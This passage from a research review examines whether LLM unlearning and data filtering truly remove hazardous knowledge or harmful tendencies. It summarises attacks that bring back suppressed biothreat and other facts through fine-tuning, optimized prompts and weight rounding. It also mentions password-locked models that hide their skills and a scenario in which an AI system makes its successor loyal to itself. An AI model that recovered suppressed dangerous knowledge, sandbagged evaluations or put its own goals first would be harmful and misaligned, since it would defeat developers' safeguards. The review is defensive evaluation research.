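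The claim about deeper damage is less secure. To test for causation, Shah and colleagues reworded questions to name more or fewer entities while asking for the same fact. After gradient ascent, rewording high-scoring questions to lower their scores raised the rate of correct answers from 37 to 62 percent. If rewording a question brings back the answer, the model had not lost the fact. The names in the original questions may have triggered the suppression, in which case gradient ascent also hides information.

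The rewording experiment is also hard to reconcile with the main result. After gradient ascent, the high-scoring questions started at 37 percent correct and the low-scoring ones at 13 percent, the opposite of what a negative correlation would suggest. WHP had barely affected the largest model's knowledge of senators, which dropped from 55.5 to 50.6 percent correct, so the survival of the original pattern there was to be expected. None of these models was tested for relearning.

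### Failure with nothing to protect

Deeb and Roger often recovered facts even when unlearning had no retain term to preserve the model's other abilities, and Kim and colleagues' defenses failed to block "purple" even though the models did not have to stay useful. Both results count against the trade-off version. The repair version can explain Deeb and Roger's result, because unlearning without a retain term does even more damage that the attacker can repair. It explains the "purple" result less well, because the attacker changed only the prompt and nothing in the weights needed repair.

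A more basic objection is that a network can evidently have general abilities without much of the hazardous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues showed by filtering training data. If the two are hard to separate in a finished model, that is because of how that model stored them, and the same subject might be less entangled in a model with a different training history. Chew and colleagues' proof assumes the entanglement, so it doesn't settle whether a different training history would reduce it.

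The birthdays are also a problem for the repair version. Invented birthdays share a sentence form with one another and with real ones, much like facts about capitals, so unlearning them should have damaged general representations too. Retraining on some birthdays should then have repaired the damage and brought back the rest, but with gradient difference it mostly did not. The repair version can explain this only if unlearning also damaged whatever was specific to each birthday but could not do the same for historical dates.

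### Late learning and hidden information

Deeb and Roger suspect that models learn facts only shallowly in fine-tuning, which would explain the differences. Another explanation is that the methods only hide information. These two explanations and entanglement make different predictions.

| Comparison | If entanglement matters | If late learning matters | If the method only hides information |
|---|---|---|---|
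| Connected and isolated facts, all learned in fine-tuning | Connected facts are harder to remove cleanly | No difference | Both kinds remain recoverable |
| The same facts, learned in pretraining or fine-tuning | No difference if they are equally entangled | Pretrained facts come back more | Both remain recoverable |
| A selective and an unselective method on pretrained facts | The selective method lasts longer | Both have difficulty | The result depends on whether each method leaves the information in place |

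Studies that keep the time of learning constant favor entanglement, since late learning alone does not predict their results. In DUSK, unlearning damaged facts that appeared in both the forget and retain documents more than facts that appeared only in the retain documents. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned facts were much harder to remove when they shared a paragraph with facts the model should keep.

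The best direct evidence for late learning is still Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment with very small models, in which locks added in fine-tuning took less data to undo. But Yu and colleagues found that models forgot the newest refusals most slowly, so learning something recently is not enough to make it easy to unlearn. Late learning also isn't necessary for forgetting to last, since CIR and a related technique largely kept historical dates from coming back even though the model had learned them in pretraining.

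Some methods clearly hide information. RMU left even the birthdays recoverable, though they were isolated and newly learned. Lee and colleagues' two student models had nearly identical outputs but relearned at very different speeds. But hiding cannot explain why gradient difference appeared to remove birthdays and not historical dates. The method and the limit on damage were the same, so the difference must come from the facts, how the model learned them, or the data used with them.

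Hiding therefore best explains why methods differ, while entanglement and late learning are rival explanations for why targets differ. These two may be partly the same explanation. After a model learns a fact early in pretraining, later knowledge may come to use some of the same weights. This can't happen with a fact added at the end, because no later knowledge follows it. One could test this by planting the same invented facts early in one model and late in another, and measuring how much their weight updates overlap with those for useful knowledge. If late facts overlap less and also come back less, entanglement could be the reason that timing matters. If the overlap is the same but late facts still come back less, late learning must matter in some other way.

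### A coding model with less hacking data

A recent commercial release shows how hard it can be to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of an open-weight model. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released model solved 81 percent, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent.

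*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the growth in hacking ability to security tasks in its reinforcement learning and security content in its general mid-training data, which a model sees between pretraining and the final stages. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, and the model had three attempts at each task.

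The version without cuts had gained 57.2 percentage points over K3, and removing the security material took away 9.5 of them, about a sixth. One would expect this if finding and exploiting flaws depends mostly on skills that ordinary programming also uses. That loss still doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent.

However, Moonshot did not set out to test entanglement. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model is K3 with substantially more computation spent on later training, so the comparison with K3 reflects much more than the choice of data. The versions with and without the cuts are a closer match, but their hacking scores don't measure whether the cuts also reduced ordinary coding ability. K3 could already solve a third of the tasks, and whatever it had learned about hacking was presumably still in the weights when the additional training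 began. General coding practice may have taught the model to use that knowledge better, in which case the high score reflects incomplete filtering as well as entanglement.

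## Do knowledge and tendencies respond to the same methods?

Moonshot's filter left most of its model's hacking ability in place, perhaps because ordinary programming teaches much of the same skill. A tendency may depend even less on particular documents. A model can learn a fact about a virus only from text that states or implies it, but ordinary text teaches most of what a model needs to say "purple", insult someone or go along with a harmful request. The results could therefore depend more on whether a target is knowledge or a tendency than on whether it is arbitrary or meaningful.

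Developers would also prefer a model to lose its weapons knowledge entirely, but it doesn't need to forget what an insult is to stop being abusive. Deeb and Roger define removal as the weights containing no information about the answer, which has no obvious counterpart for a tendency. Their relearning test is also harder to apply to tendencies. Training a model on some virology facts does not teach it unrelated ones, but training it on a few abusive replies teaches it to be abusive in general. If the tendency returns after this training, the model may have learned it again, so the test doesn't show whether it was still in the weights.

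### Filtering out harmful text

Developers commonly filter offensive text out of pretraining data, usually alongside other measures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed "not safe for work" material, then trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final model.

O'Brien and colleagues noted that their success with filtering was hard to reconcile with two other studies from 2025. Their filtered models had withstood long training on biothreat papers, but the other studies found that filtering out harmful or toxic text could make a model less safe after safety training.

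In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that they had scored for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They taught every model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Before the math training, all the models they compared complied with almost no harmful requests. Afterward, the model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent, while one pretrained only on text scored 0 complied with 43.8 percent.

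Adding safer versions of harmful text worked much better than leaving the harmful text out. Rewriting mildly harmful text to explain its context and risks lowered compliance to 33.6 percent. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the worst text lowered it to 25.1 percent, and educational articles about why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues conclude that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. The evidence for adding text is stronger than the evidence that filtering alone does harm, which is fairly weak because the increase was only 5 points. Keeping only text with a score of 0 removed a lot of mildly sensitive material as well as toxic writing.

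Their best method depends on the model recognizing harmful text. They inserted a special marker throughout unsafe passages in pretraining. When the finished model writes an answer, the system repeatedly discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance after the math training was about 8 percent with this method, compared with about 30 percent when they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning.

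### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further and added toxic text to clean data. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model design with about a billion parameters, on a filtered web corpus plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied 4chan's share of the total from 0 to 25 percent, in steps of 5 percentage points.

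They then tried to make the models less toxic by prompting, fine-tuning and steering. Steering shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity as the model writes. An automatic classifier rated the answers from 0 to 100. The table also gives the loss on ordinary web text. A higher loss means more damage to the model's general ability.

| | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
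|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model without intervention but less toxic after every intervention, though the difference was small with ordinary fine-tuning. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more than the clean one, so weak steering is a fairer basis for judging it. Under weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic and had much lower loss than the clean model under strong steering. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model was still less toxic than the clean model under each intervention, but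 its toxicity under weak steering (20.09) was higher than the clean model's under strong steering (13.33). Above 10 percent 4chan data, toxicity under steering began to rise again.

Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by entanglement. They represent each feature i that a network has learned by a direction vᵢ of length 1 in its activations, and define the feature's entanglement as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

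If this number is close to 1, changing the feature also changes some other feature. One test of the idea used a tiny network that had to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, so some overlap was unavoidable. A feature that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others, and the overlap shrank with more examples of it. A model that has seen little toxic text might likewise represent toxicity along a direction it also uses for unrelated things. The evidence from the Olmo models is less direct. Simple classifiers detected toxicity slightly more accurately from the activations of a model trained on 4chan.

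They also ran an automated search for prompts that would make the models comply with 200 harmful requests. Without steering, the search succeeded on 80 percent of requests for the clean model and 82 percent for the 4chan model. With strong steering, it succeeded on 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. That difference is 15 requests and could be partly chance.

Frequent exposure seems to have the opposite effect on facts. Wu and colleagues found that facts were harder to unlearn when a model had learned them in several wordings. Steering controls toxicity but leaves it in the weights. That may be enough for a company that runs the model itself, but it would not be enough for a model with public weights, because anyone could switch the steering off.

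### The same kinds of attack on both targets

O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two of the 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They measured how often each model complied with 250 harmful requests under several attacks. The fine-tuning attacks used 3,900 examples and ran for 1,218 steps.

The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, but it was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance. Both models resisted the automated prompt search and the attack on activations fairly well, and their general abilities were about the same.

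Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, was effective on these models. On biothreat knowledge, filtering had been the most durable defense, while a little fine-tuning on Wikipedia had undone circuit breaking. The better method therefore depended on the target, and a developer who tested only on harmful requests would probably have chosen the wrong one for biology.

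Other differences confound the comparison, however. The biothreat models were four times larger, and the attacks on them were much longer. The fine-tuning also taught different things, since biology papers contain facts that the model has to learn one by one, while examples of compliance all demonstrate the same behavior.

### A hypothesis about where the target comes from

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering works on knowledge because precise facts come from a small subset of documents. They suggest that a model can show toxicity or attempted compliance without having seen examples, because neither requires precise facts. They describe their tests on the smaller models as evidence for this explanation.

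The hypothesis explains why filtering might fail to remove a tendency, but not why filtering might make it worse. Explaining that still requires the account in *Safety Pretraining*, that a model must recognize harmful requests to refuse them reliably.

Models seem to have less trouble recognizing filtered material when it is a whole subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, models trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did. The paper suggests that these models only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a different way, so models can't recognize it by this method. Consistent with the paper's explanation, classifiers trained on the filtered models' activations could separate medical text from other text almost as well as without filtering, but were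 poor at separating neurology from infectious disease.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test for the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining*, because they tried to reduce a tendency by filtering the pretraining data and partly succeeded. Their baseline was the same unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model that O'Brien and colleagues had used. For comparison, they trained a second model without most of the text that discusses AI systems (about 9 percent of the pretraining data). They then gave both models scenarios with two options. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the system's own.

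The unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time and the filtered model 31 percent. On questions from a separate set of sources, the rates were 40 and 22 percent. Filtering can evidently weaken a tendency, at least when identifiable documents describe it. But adding invented documents about AI systems that behave well (about 1 percent of the training data) lowered the rates to 9 and 6 percent without any filtering.

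One of their results also resembles that of the 4chan experiment. A model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI chose the misaligned option more often at first (51 percent), but after safety training it chose that option less often than the unfiltered model. The test uses single questions with two answers, so it measures what a model predicts an AI assistant would choose and may not reflect how the model would act over a long task.

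It isn't clear when developers should add such documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding them in the last 1 percent of pretraining. After safety training, their model chose the misaligned option 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents had appeared throughout. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) instead favors starting early, based on how often models comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on math.

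These results suggest that knowledge and tendencies differ only in degree. The relevant factor may be how many other documents would teach a model the same thing. There may be almost none for an obscure virology fact, while a good deal of ordinary code would teach hacking. Nearly every example of a helpful assistant would teach a model to go along with a request.

### Different objectives for finished models

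The distinction may also matter for methods that change a finished model. Atil and colleagues developed one objective for dangerous knowledge and another for toxicity, and tested them on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The knowledge objective is a version of RMU that uses only the direction of a model's activations, not their size. It also adjusts the retain weight automatically during training.

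For toxicity, they trained a classifier at each of several layers to find the direction that best separates toxic from other text. The forget loss is

L = average over toxic texts of Σᵢ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the activation at layer i on the last token and wᵢ is that layer's toxicity direction. Minimizing it makes the activations orthogonal to the toxicity directions. Each layer needs its own direction because toxicity looks different at different depths. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 would mean that they were identical.

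Atil and colleagues found that the knowledge objective, RMU, reduced toxic output by only 2 to 3 percent, while the toxicity objective reduced it by 6 to 24 percent. This fits the idea that the two kinds of target need different methods, but the number of layers could explain part of the gap. RMU targets activations at one layer, whereas the main toxicity experiments used nine, and toxicity objectives that used only one or two layers also had little effect. The study does not report whether the toxicity objective can remove knowledge.

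The knowledge objective was unreliable even for removing knowledge. It gave the best balance of forgetting and general ability on three of the models, but its combined score on Llama was zero, which implies that general knowledge had dropped to guessing level. The study didn't test relearning for either target, so it can't show whether knowledge or toxicity is easier to remove permanently.

*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* gives a more specific reason to expect difficulty in removing tendencies. The paper warns that the representations behind tendencies such as deceptiveness or power-seeking are often common across training texts. CIR leaves common representations alone, so it could fail to remove the tendency.

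This is a prediction, because the paper tests CIR only on facts. It agrees with O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis, but both rely on much the same assumption, that facts are rare and tendencies widespread, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

### Predicting from a word ban or a backdoor

If the distinction holds, a word ban is a reasonable stand-in for refusal training on weapons questions. In both cases the model has the information and must not use it, so the failure of preference training to block "purple" under attack is relevant to refusal training. But that failure is weak evidence about whether unlearning or filtering can remove a virology fact. Even if a developer deleted every document containing "purple" from the training data, the model could still copy the word from a prompt. Filtering would probably look weak in that test, though it is the most durable defense researchers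 have found for biothreat questions.

Most planted backdoors have the same limitation. In Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models, a single good demonstration often brought back a hidden skill because the model still had the skill and had only learned not to show it. This result can help predict whether fine-tuning would get past a model's refusals or its deliberate underperformance on a biology test, but not how much training a model would need to learn biology it had never seen.

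Most successful transfers so far are between targets of the same kind. Guo and colleagues' training on simple rules carried over to safety rules, which also concern how a model should behave. Lee and colleagues' method slowed relearning of both harmless subjects and WMDP material, all of which are knowledge or skills. By contrast, Atil and colleagues' knowledge objective did little to reduce toxicity, and filtering protected against biothreat training but barely against training on compliance.

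No study has applied one method to all four combinations of arbitrary or meaningful knowledge and arbitrary or meaningful tendencies, so which of the two divisions matters more is still a judgment. Many safety tests also mix knowledge with willingness. For example, O'Brien and colleagues had GPT-4o grade both whether a model tried to comply with harmful requests and whether it succeeded. A model can do better on such a test by refusing more often or by knowing less, and a single score does not distinguish between the two.

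## Which measurement choices change the result whatever the target?

Grading knowledge and willingness together can change a result, and so can other measurement choices. Two testbeds may therefore disagree even if their targets are equally hard to suppress. A choice can favor one kind of target by making its suppression look more successful than it was. Researchers have rarely tested for this bias directly, so its direction is an inference for most choices.

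### Judging by the output alone

In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tried to match unlearning methods without changing any weights. They used prompts that told the model to act as if it did not know a subject, and filters that checked questions or answers. They assumed that users can reach the model only through a company's service and do not attack it.

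On 300 questions about Harry Potter, the prompt halved Llama-2-7B's score for familiarity with the books. Llama-2-13B with the prompt did better than Llama-2-7B fine-tuned for 20 steps, and GPT-4 with the prompt did best. But the prompt lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent, while fine-tuning for 120 steps lowered it only to 55.7 percent.

On TOFU, the prompt had no effect, but a filter that searched the answers for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92 to 100 percent of the answers it should have blocked and none of the others. The filter worked because almost every question concerns one named author. WMDP has no such keyword, so a language model judged whether each question would suit a general college exam, and the main model had to answer the unsuitable ones incorrectly. Accuracy on biology fell from 63.7 to 47.5 percent, compared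 with 31.2 percent for RMU.

Judging only the output therefore favors arbitrary targets with a clear label, such as a name or the word "purple". Thaker and colleagues provide some direct support for this because they tried filters on both kinds of target, but they used a different filter for each.

The way researchers score the output also matters. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 measures on 30 models trained on TOFU facts in various forms and 30 trained on similar text without those facts. ROUGE, a common measure of overlap with the correct answer, gave the model that knew the facts the higher score in only 79 percent of random pairings between the two groups. Matching phrases unrelated to the fact can raise a model's score. The test requires models that certainly never learned the target, so it is much easier to run on planted facts than on hazardous knowledge.

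### Testing on the examples used for unlearning

A method may suppress the examples in its forget set without suppressing the underlying knowledge. Chew and colleagues' image-and-text benchmark, GEMMU, uses five images of each subject for unlearning and ten others, with reworded questions, for testing. In a representative case, accuracy was lower on the training examples than on the held-out ones for forgotten subjects, and higher for retained subjects, so testing on the training examples would overstate the method's success. The gap was much larger for questions with images than for text-only questions. Chew and colleagues also reviewed eight earlier benchmarks, of which five did not separate training from test examples and three did so only partly.

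The result can also depend on whether a question identifies its subject by picture or by name. After unlearning with RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about pictures of the subjects it was meant to forget fell from 88.8 to 2.5 percent. When the questions named the subjects instead, accuracy fell only from 86.3 to 83.9 percent. RMU stopped the model from connecting the pictures to information about the subjects, but did not remove that information.

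Chew and colleagues accept that testing on the training examples may be adequate when the target is an exact string, such as a credit card number. Such testing therefore probably inflates results more for meaningful targets, which tend to be broader and can appear in many forms missing from the forget set. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) add in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that when the target is a general concept, the test questions may be the only definition of what the model should forget, which encourages researchers to fit their methods to those questions. Neither paper compares the size of the effect on arbitrary and meaningful targets.

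### Using one setting for every method

Chew and colleagues also compared RMU with KL minimization, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained data. They scored each method by its held-out accuracy on retained subjects minus that on forgotten ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU scored clearly higher and KL minimization had no apparent effect. At 0.00005, KL minimization scored much higher than RMU.

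A method can also appear useless at the wrong setting. Training Qwen3-VL-8B to say it did not know about certain fruits worked at only one of four learning rates. At the other three, accuracy had hardly changed after eight passes through the data. Yet five of the eight earlier benchmarks used the same settings for every method.

When Chew and colleagues tuned each method separately, gradient difference ranked first on one model and second on the other. It beat MANU, a newer method that had outperformed it on an earlier benchmark. But on LLaVA, gradient difference lowered multiple-choice accuracy on pictures of retained subjects from 72.3 to 48.5 percent.

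Using the same settings for both kinds of target favors whichever kind the settings happen to suit. This is an inference, but it applies to some of the evidence that planted facts are easier to remove. Chew and colleagues used identical settings when they found that planted knowledge disappeared faster than pretrained knowledge. Their comparison treated both kinds equally, but it does not show how each would respond to settings chosen for it.

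### Whether a test reveals knowledge or teaches it

If fine-tuning brings back an answer, the model may have retained it or learned it during the test. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that a model can learn during the test even when the training examples concern different people. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors and fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have remembered those authors and must have picked up patterns that the questions share.

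They argue that attack prompts can also carry information. Łucki and colleagues' prompt search had reached nearly 55 percent accuracy on WMDP's roughly 1,300 biology questions. Feng and colleagues compare the information in that many answers with the capacity of a 100-token prompt:

answers: 1,300 × log₂(4) × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

prompt: 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits

The 4 is the number of options per question, and 32,000 is approximately the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary. The prompt could in principle encode all those answers, but that doesn't show that it does, and Łucki and colleagues had optimized their prompts on fewer than ten questions.

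Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the biology questions until it overfitted to them, then used seven questions to optimize a prompt on that copy. When they gave the prompt to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. They conclude that the prompt injected knowledge, but it may instead have made the model better at guessing from the answer choices. Either way, an attack can raise an untreated model's score, so a higher score after an attack does not prove that the model had hidden knowledge.

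They propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and reflect how people will use it. In practice, they recommend limiting how much information an attack may add, reporting results in several answer formats, and testing whether the model has memorized particular passages. Memorized passages show that unlearning failed, but a model that hasn't memorized them may still retain the content.

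A control model can help separate remembering from learning. Dorna and colleagues compare how fast a treated model relearns with how fast a model trained only on the retained data learns the same material. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) makes the same comparison for models that handle images, giving both models the same amount of training.

Still, slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned a grammar with several levels of rules and then lost some of the rules in fine-tuning. After moderate fine-tuning, it relearned the lost higher-level rules much faster than a new network learned them, but after long fine-tuning it no longer had this advantage. It always relearned the lowest level more slowly than a new network did, because training first had to undo the suppression.

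The choice of training text can reverse the result for the same secret. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a model whose weights had been edited to suppress a secret produced it again after one step of training on the secret itself. Fifty steps of training on background text from the same domain left the secret's probability below 0.3 percent. A probe of the model's activations still detected the secret, so training on background text had failed to reveal it.

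If a test teaches the model the answers, suppression looks less effective than it was. This error is probably larger for meaningful targets than for carefully built arbitrary ones. Deeb and Roger chose birthdays that give no clues about one another, while biology questions often have related content and guessable answers. With planted facts, researchers can also use the model from before the planting as a control. However, TOFU shows that invented facts can share patterns too, and historical dates, which are fairly independent, still came back in Deeb and Roger's test. Teaching is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference between their birthdays and pretrained facts.

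### How the model gives its answer

The answer format alone can make an attack look successful or useless. Feng and colleagues applied one prompt attack to an unlearned model and scored its answers to the WMDP biology questions in two ways. The model scored 53.9 percent when they took the most probable letter among A, B, C and D, but 26.3 percent when they checked the text it wrote. Similarly, fine-tuning attacks restored the original accuracy when the researchers compared the probabilities of the letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after unlearning with NPO.

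Feng and colleagues compared these formats only on WMDP, so their results do not show that one kind of target benefits more. But TOFU usually scores written answers and WMDP multiple-choice letters, so comparing published results from the two benchmarks mixes a difference in targets with a difference in format.

### The form of the sentences

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that an unequal comparison in BLUR, a benchmark from 2025, exaggerated the advantage of same-topic text in bringing back forgotten material. Researchers have often assumed that such text works best, and BLUR's results supported them. BLUR trained for a fixed number of passes over sets of different sizes, so some sets gave the model more training steps than others. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues equalized the steps and took the best result during training, most of the advantage disappeared.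 On Harry Potter, meaningless placeholder text worked about as well as text about the books.

They then separated topic from sentence form using TOFU. The model had to forget ten authors, and the test asked for the authors' full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, while the other asked for the full names of different authors. They measured similarity of form as

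similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text)

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Average similarity to the test material was 0.45 for the questions about other authors' names and 0.23 for the other questions about the same authors. After 23 training steps, the questions about other authors' names had brought back 80 percent of the forgotten names. The questions about the same authors had brought back none, even after 47 steps. A control model that had never seen the forgotten authors also gave none of the names after either kind of training, so the retraining had not taught them.

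The reason seems to be that unlearning mainly suppressed the standard wording of the answers. When the researchers gave the treated model the opening of an answer without the name, it filled in the name correctly about 90 percent of the time. Rewording the forget questions in varied ways before unlearning largely solved this problem. With enough unlearning, retraining no longer brought the names back.

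Sentence form also mattered for pretrained knowledge. Retraining on questions about other fictional worlds restored answers about Harry Potter better than retraining on passages about Harry himself, although those passages contained answers to half of the test questions. For a biochemistry text from WMDP's forget set, retraining on meaningless text with the same sentence structure almost fully restored the suppressed answers. These tests were very small, with ten questions on Harry Potter and five on biochemistry.

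The effect therefore appears with both kinds of target. It may count against arbitrary targets more often, because generated datasets tend to repeat a few sentence patterns, but nobody has tested this on matched datasets. A shared form does not always produce the effect, since the birthdays share a form but mostly stayed forgotten after unlearning with gradient difference.

### Direct and multi-step questions

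A model that no longer answers a direct question may still use the fact in its reasoning. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote questions that require a forgotten fact but don't state it. For example, they asked on which continent a man held citizenship, so the model had to use his country without naming it. They took facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter books, and tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

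The table shows what percentage of its original accuracy the model lost through unlearning. Chain questions require the model to link two facts, elimination questions require it to rule out alternatives, and backward questions require it to reason from a false consequence to a false premise.

| Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy lost, percent (Qian and colleagues) | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
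| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look equally effective on direct questions but very different on backward questions. RMU looks far more effective on elimination questions than on direct ones, so multi-step questions do not always reveal more remaining knowledge. Elimination questions also narrow the possible answers, so some correct answers may be guesses.

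Qian and colleagues then tried to recover the answers by sampling different responses, repeating key words in the question, or rounding the weights to lower precision. None of these attacks supplies the missing facts, so they fit Feng and colleagues' first principle better than fine-tuning does. Recovery was higher for multi-step questions than for direct ones in 40 of the 54 combinations of model, method and attack. After gradient ascent on Llama, rounding alone restored more than 85 percent of the suppressed answers to both kinds of question.

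Asking only direct questions probably overstates the success of unlearning or suppression more for meaningful targets than for arbitrary ones, because real knowledge is connected to many other facts that can reveal it. An invented birthday has almost no such connections unless the experimenter adds them. The study did not test this comparison because it included no isolated invented facts.

### Retain sets that ignore context

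A retain set can also miss the damage that matters most, the loss of a dangerous concept's legitimate uses, because many retain sets cover unrelated subjects. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) built 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples covering 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. It fine-tuned models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. A language model scored the harmfulness of answers to harmful questions and the helpfulness of answers to harmless ones, both from 0 to 1. Separation is helpfulness minus harmfulness.

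| Qwen-2.5-3B (Kale and Harris) | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.65 | 0.52 | −0.13 |
| Gradient difference | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Refusal training | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned on the harmless half only | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

Gradient difference destroyed the harmless uses as well as the harmful ones, which is visible only when helpfulness is also scored. On harmfulness alone, it looks as good as never having trained on the harmful examples. Unlearning also fell short of that baseline in Llama 3.1 8B, where RMU, the best of the four unlearning methods, reached a separation of 0.31, compared with 0.62 for the model trained only on harmless examples.

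These figures may understate what the methods can do, because Kale and Harris used shared, untuned settings. They also planted the harmful answers by fine-tuning and left out the most catastrophic subjects. ConceptGuard is therefore a rare test of targets that are meaningful but planted, and its results may not apply to weapons knowledge learned in pretraining.

A retain set of unrelated questions probably favors meaningful targets, because it doesn't measure the loss of their legitimate uses. The safe questions in WMDP++ revealed a similar loss near WMDP's biology questions. An invented author has few legitimate uses outside the dataset, so such a retain set misses less. Kale and Harris included no arbitrary concepts, so this comparison is also an inference.
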